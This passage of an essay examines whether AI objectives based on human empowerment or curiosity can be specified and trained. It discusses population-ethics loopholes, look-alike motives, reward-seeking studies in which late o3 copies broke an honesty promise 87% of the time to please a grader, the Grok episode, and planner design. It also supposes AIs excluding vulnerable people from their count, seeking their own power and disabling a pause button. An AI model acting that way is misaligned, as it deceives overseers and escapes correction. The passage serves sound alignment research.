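The sum handles death best. When a person with 2 bits dies, it falls by 2 bits whether or not the dead still count, because a person at 0 bits adds nothing. But the sum doesn't account for inequality, and it can be higher for a large population with very little power than for a smaller one with more. Five people with 1 bit each total 5 bits, while two people with 2 bits each total only 4, so given enough resources the AI might fill the world with prisoners who could choose between two meals. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the corresponding result about happiness the repugnant conclusion.

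An agent that maximizes the minimum empowerment across humans has a score that depends only on the least empowered person. If the dead don't count, killing one of two equally empowered people leaves the score unchanged, and killing someone less empowered than everyone else raises it.

A small change to Heitzig and Potham's formula would remove the reward for killing. The AI could give each person a score of 1 − 2^(−ξI) and add up the scores. At ξ = 1, someone with 2 bits scores 0.75 and a dead person scores 0, so a death always lowers the total, whether or not the dead stay in the sum. As long as the population is fixed, this total ranks outcomes exactly as P does, so it protects a person's last choice equally well. But it breaks the requirement that adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged, since that person would now add 1. It also brings back the problem of the prisoners,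 because four people with 1 bit each have a total score of 2, while two people with 2 bits each have a total of only 1.5.

### Who counts as human

All of these measures assume that the AI can tell who the people are, and anyone it fails to include is in the bystander's position. Salge and Polani say that a robot has to find the human in its surroundings and work out what that person can do and perceive, and that this is not trivial. Heitzig and Potham list the question of who counts as human alongside population ethics.

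An AI could make accidental mistakes about who counts as human, but its objective could also bias it toward leaving people out. Suppose two people have 2 bits each and a third, a man in a coma, has 0. With all three in the sum, P is −0.58. If the AI's definition of a human excludes the man in the coma, P is 1. The formula's main attraction is that it puts the people with the least power first, but an AI that could influence the definition would gain most by excluding those same people, such as newborn babies and people with severe dementia.

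A plain sum gives an AI an incentive to include too many people. It could raise its score by counting chatbots as people, or by making a million copies of one uploaded person, each with as much weight as anyone born. Under P, each of those copies would lower the score, and deleting copies would raise it if deleted people no longer counted. Designers who disagree about whether an upload is a person would therefore also disagree about whether the AI should make as many uploads as possible or none.

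Taking the decision away from the AI would help, for instance by having it use a public register of births. But people would have to keep the register up to date, or it would leave out the next generation, as the fixed list does. They would also have to keep the AI from influencing the entries, because each new entry would change the AI's score.

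## Whether training can give an AI either objective

Developers can give a language model a goal only indirectly, by scoring what it does on many tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more common. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reduces this kind of selection to how often each action earns a reward in each situation, a quantity that contains no information about why the model acted. A developer who rewards curious behaviour therefore strengthens every motive that produces it in training.

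### Motives that look alike in training

Alexander's AI that wants to know the position of every atom would prefer an empty solar system. His Astral Codex Ten essay describes two more motives that could pass for curiosity. One AI is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It explores well, but it might forbid people to have children, because it doesn't care what those children would do and they would only complicate the world. Another AI prefers whatever is most complex in the mathematical sense. It finds people more interesting than moon rocks, as Musk hopes, but it finds random noise more interesting than people. A test that offered it only rocks and people would not reveal its preference for noise.

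Training an AI to empower humans could also instill a different goal that earns the same reward. Suppose developers reward an assistant whenever a person can reach more rooms. It might come to want people to have options, or it might come to want doors to be open. Either goal would lead it to open doors in training, but an assistant with the second goal would be satisfied with open doors even if everyone in the building had died.

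More training doesn't necessarily produce the right kind of curiosity. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a set of exploration tasks come from the kind of curiosity its developers want, 9% come from a wish to know where every atom is, and 90% come from habits that involve neither. Attempts from either motive earn the full reward, and attempts from habit earn half. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the shares after one round are 1.8%, 16.4% and 81.8%. After ten rounds they are 9.9%, 89.2% and 0.9%. The model then looks curious almost all the time, but the dangerous motive is still nine times as common as the safe one, and further rounds won't change that ratio. The developers would need a task on which the two motives lead to different behaviour, and there may not be one until the AI can empty a solar system.

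Biologists describe selection of this kind with the Price equation:

change in the average of m = Cov(w, m)/(average of w) + transmission

Here m is how strongly an individual shows a trait, w is how many offspring that individual leaves, and the covariance measures how much the two vary together. The transmission term covers changes between parent and offspring. In a language model, attempts take the place of individuals and reward determines w. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on features inside a model, which are patterns of activity identified by a separate tool, while the model trains on school mathematics problems. The experiment reads the features at the network's twelfth layer and trains only later layers, so a given text always produces the same features and any shift must come from the model writing different texts. Over 20 training steps, a feature's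 initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it shifted, though features differed in how far they shifted.

A trait can spread in this way just because it tends to accompany rewarded behaviour. If a model's most curious answers also treated people as specimens, rewarding curiosity could make that attitude more common too.

### Learning to please the grader

Any reward is also consistent with a model wanting to do what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's attempts. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this motive reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, in which a model earns reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A model that thinks "the grader likes exploration, so I'll explore" is seeking reward without hacking it, because it does what its designers wanted, even though its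 motive isn't curiosity.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect this motive. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model puts the grader's preferences above those of users. The researchers used training documents rather than a prompt because a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test. They gave the grader and users opposite preferences because models that had learned only one party's preference tended to attribute it to everyone else.

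To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to copies of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies favored the grader more. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the results changed comparatively little.

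In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
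|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that training had made the model more honest. A company that rewarded an AI for protecting people's freedom could make the same mistake.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. So this kind of training can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always do so, and the two studies don't show which differences between the models explain the different results.

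Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply the missing theory. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one such pressure, and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for one puzzle helps only with similar puzzles, but asking what the grader will check can help almost anywhere, so practice at it in one environment carries over to the rest. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts very rare, provided that reasoning about reward gives some advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better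 at a task directly doesn't make reward-seeking more effective, which *Physics of RL* calls probably unrealistic. One commenter objected that reward-seeking might never be worth learning if it depended on the same task-specific skills anyway.

Curiosity is also useful in many environments, since an agent that looks around before acting will often do better. Varied training could therefore produce an AI that investigates everything it meets. But it would have learned to investigate because doing so helped, and it might stop when it no longer did, like the AI that studied metallurgy only to get its titanium cubes. The same reasoning favours the AI's own empowerment over human empowerment, because having more options helps the AI with nearly every task, while giving people more options helps it only where a grader rewards that. *Physics of RL* mentions seeking power as a means to other ends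 as another pattern that the toy model could describe.

Developers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to test a supposedly curious AI. They could teach one copy that its grader rewards exploration and another that its grader rewards finishing quickly. If the second copy stopped exploring, the AI never valued exploration for its own sake. If it kept exploring, the developers would still not know which of Alexander's kinds of curiosity it had.

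The best evidence for optimism comes from training models directly on good behaviour. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding models in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved their results on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) repeated this on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, with 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. The model improved in subject areas left out of its training, and it held up better when prompts pressed it to adopt a bad persona. Two other models improved much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

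Training can therefore spread a trait well beyond the situations in which developers rewarded it, and nothing suggests that concern for people's freedom would be an exception. But a model that had only learned to please graders could also do well on alignment tests, so developers can't tell from better scores alone whether a model has learned that concern.

### Curiosity as a training aid

Developers of language models already reward something like curiosity, because ordinary training makes models repetitive. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's answers even on questions it hadn't yet solved. Eventually the trained model solved fewer of its training questions than the original model did when both had the same number of tries.

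*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model proposed research ideas and earned reward based on how well they performed when a computer ran them. Late in training, 119 of 128 proposals were one of two ideas. The model had also started thinking for less time, apparently because longer thinking led to complicated ideas that failed to run more often. The researchers tried some preliminary remedies, including reducing the reward when ideas were too similar.

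Such a penalty has much the same effect as a novelty bonus. Suppose a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 point, and any answer earns an extra 0.2/√N points the N-th time the model gives it. A wrong answer earns 0.2 the first time but only 0.02 the hundredth time, so the model would earn more by trying a new answer. But a new wrong answer earns only 0.2, while the correct answer earns more than 1 point every time the model gives it. Training would therefore weaken any tendency to keep seeking novelty after it stopped being useful.

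An AI with learning as its final goal would instead lose interest in the problem once it had solved it, and look for another. The bonus is also computed only during training, so the finished model keeps only the habits that the bonus helped to form.

### Musk's attempts with Grok

The methods that Yudkowsky and Soares describe for Grok, xAI's chatbot, aim at truthful answers more than at curiosity. Their If Anyone Builds It site says that in 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that he had tried changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, but that the problem was in the underlying model. He complained that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He next planned to remove the material he thought had contaminated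 the training data and train new versions on the rest.

A model can follow a prompt without wanting anything new. Filtering the training data changes what a model learns from, but doesn't reward it for learning. Neither method would give an AI the goal of understanding the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the Grok episode on nobody knowing how to engineer exact desires into an AI. They may be right that nobody knows how, but one badly chosen instruction is weak evidence for it, because the instruction wasn't an attempt to change what Grok wanted.

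Alexander sees a practical disadvantage in making curiosity the goal. Companies can sell an AI that follows orders, so they discover many of its faults while it is still doing office work. It isn't clear what job a maximally curious AI would do, so its developers would have fewer chances to find out what they had built before it became a superintelligence.

### Writing the objective in

Designers can compute a reward exactly and still not get the objective they want. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right instead. Similarly, the designers of the curious game-playing agents wrote a formula for curiosity, but each agent's network learned whatever behaviour the formula had rewarded so far.

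Heitzig and Potham assume a different design. Their AI has an explicit world model, which contains the possible states of the world, the results of each action, and how people would behave if they had various goals. Before acting, the AI uses this model to calculate how much long-term power people would have after each available action. The formula for human power directly determines what the AI does, so the AI doesn't have to learn a motive from rewards and can't learn the wrong one. A designer could make the planner curious by replacing this formula with expected information gain.

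The AI then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

2^(βQ)

where Q is people's long-term power after the action, in bits, and β sets how strictly the AI maximises. At β = 1, it chooses an action twice as often as one that scores 1 bit less. At β = 10, it does so 1,024 times as often.

Heitzig and Potham don't make β as large as possible because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power and the world model to contain mistakes. A strict maximiser would seek out the action that these errors overrate most. Suppose the AI has a hundred ordinary actions with equal scores and one terrible action, such as sedating everyone while it builds them a better city, that scores 3 bits higher because of a flaw in the model. A strict maximiser would always choose the terrible action. The AI would choose it 7% of the time at β = 1 and 84% of the time at β = 3.

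A low β creates the opposite danger, that the AI will sometimes do things it correctly expects to be harmful. If it has one good option and one that would leave people 20 bits worse off, it picks the harmful one about once in a million choices at β = 1. An AI that faced a million such choices would probably make the wrong one at least once. Designers would therefore want to rule out some actions, even if the AI chose among the rest with some randomness.

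Errors in the AI's model of human behaviour are especially problematic. Suppose the AI offers a woman eight options on a screen, in a language that it wrongly believes she can read. It calculates that she can have whichever she wants, which gives her 3 bits of power. But she can't read the options and picks at random, so her power is −3 bits, the same as for the student whose career the AI chose at random. The AI may not discover its mistake, because it doesn't try to learn what she wants, and someone who presses the fourth button at random looks just like someone who wanted the fourth option.

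The AI's decisions can also keep it from discovering its mistakes. If it predicts that she would pause it too often and disables the pause button, it never finds out whether that prediction was right. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that using a model to make decisions will sometimes change the behaviour the model predicts. They suggest asking the model counterfactual questions, which here might mean asking what she would do if the button still worked.

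The world model also depends on training. Heitzig and Potham leave the training of that model out of their paper and hope to draw its possible human goals from what language models have already learned. If the model's concept of a human covers only people who can walk and talk, the planner will empower those people and ignore the rest. This is the same look-alike problem, but in a learned concept instead of a learned motive. It should be easier to deal with, though, because designers can compare the world model's predictions with what people really do.

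Nobody has yet shown that the approach works at scale. The exact calculation works backwards from every possible final state, which is feasible only in small worlds, and Heitzig and Potham plan to develop faster estimates. Developers train the most capable AIs largely by reward, and those systems have no separate planner that anyone could write the formula into.
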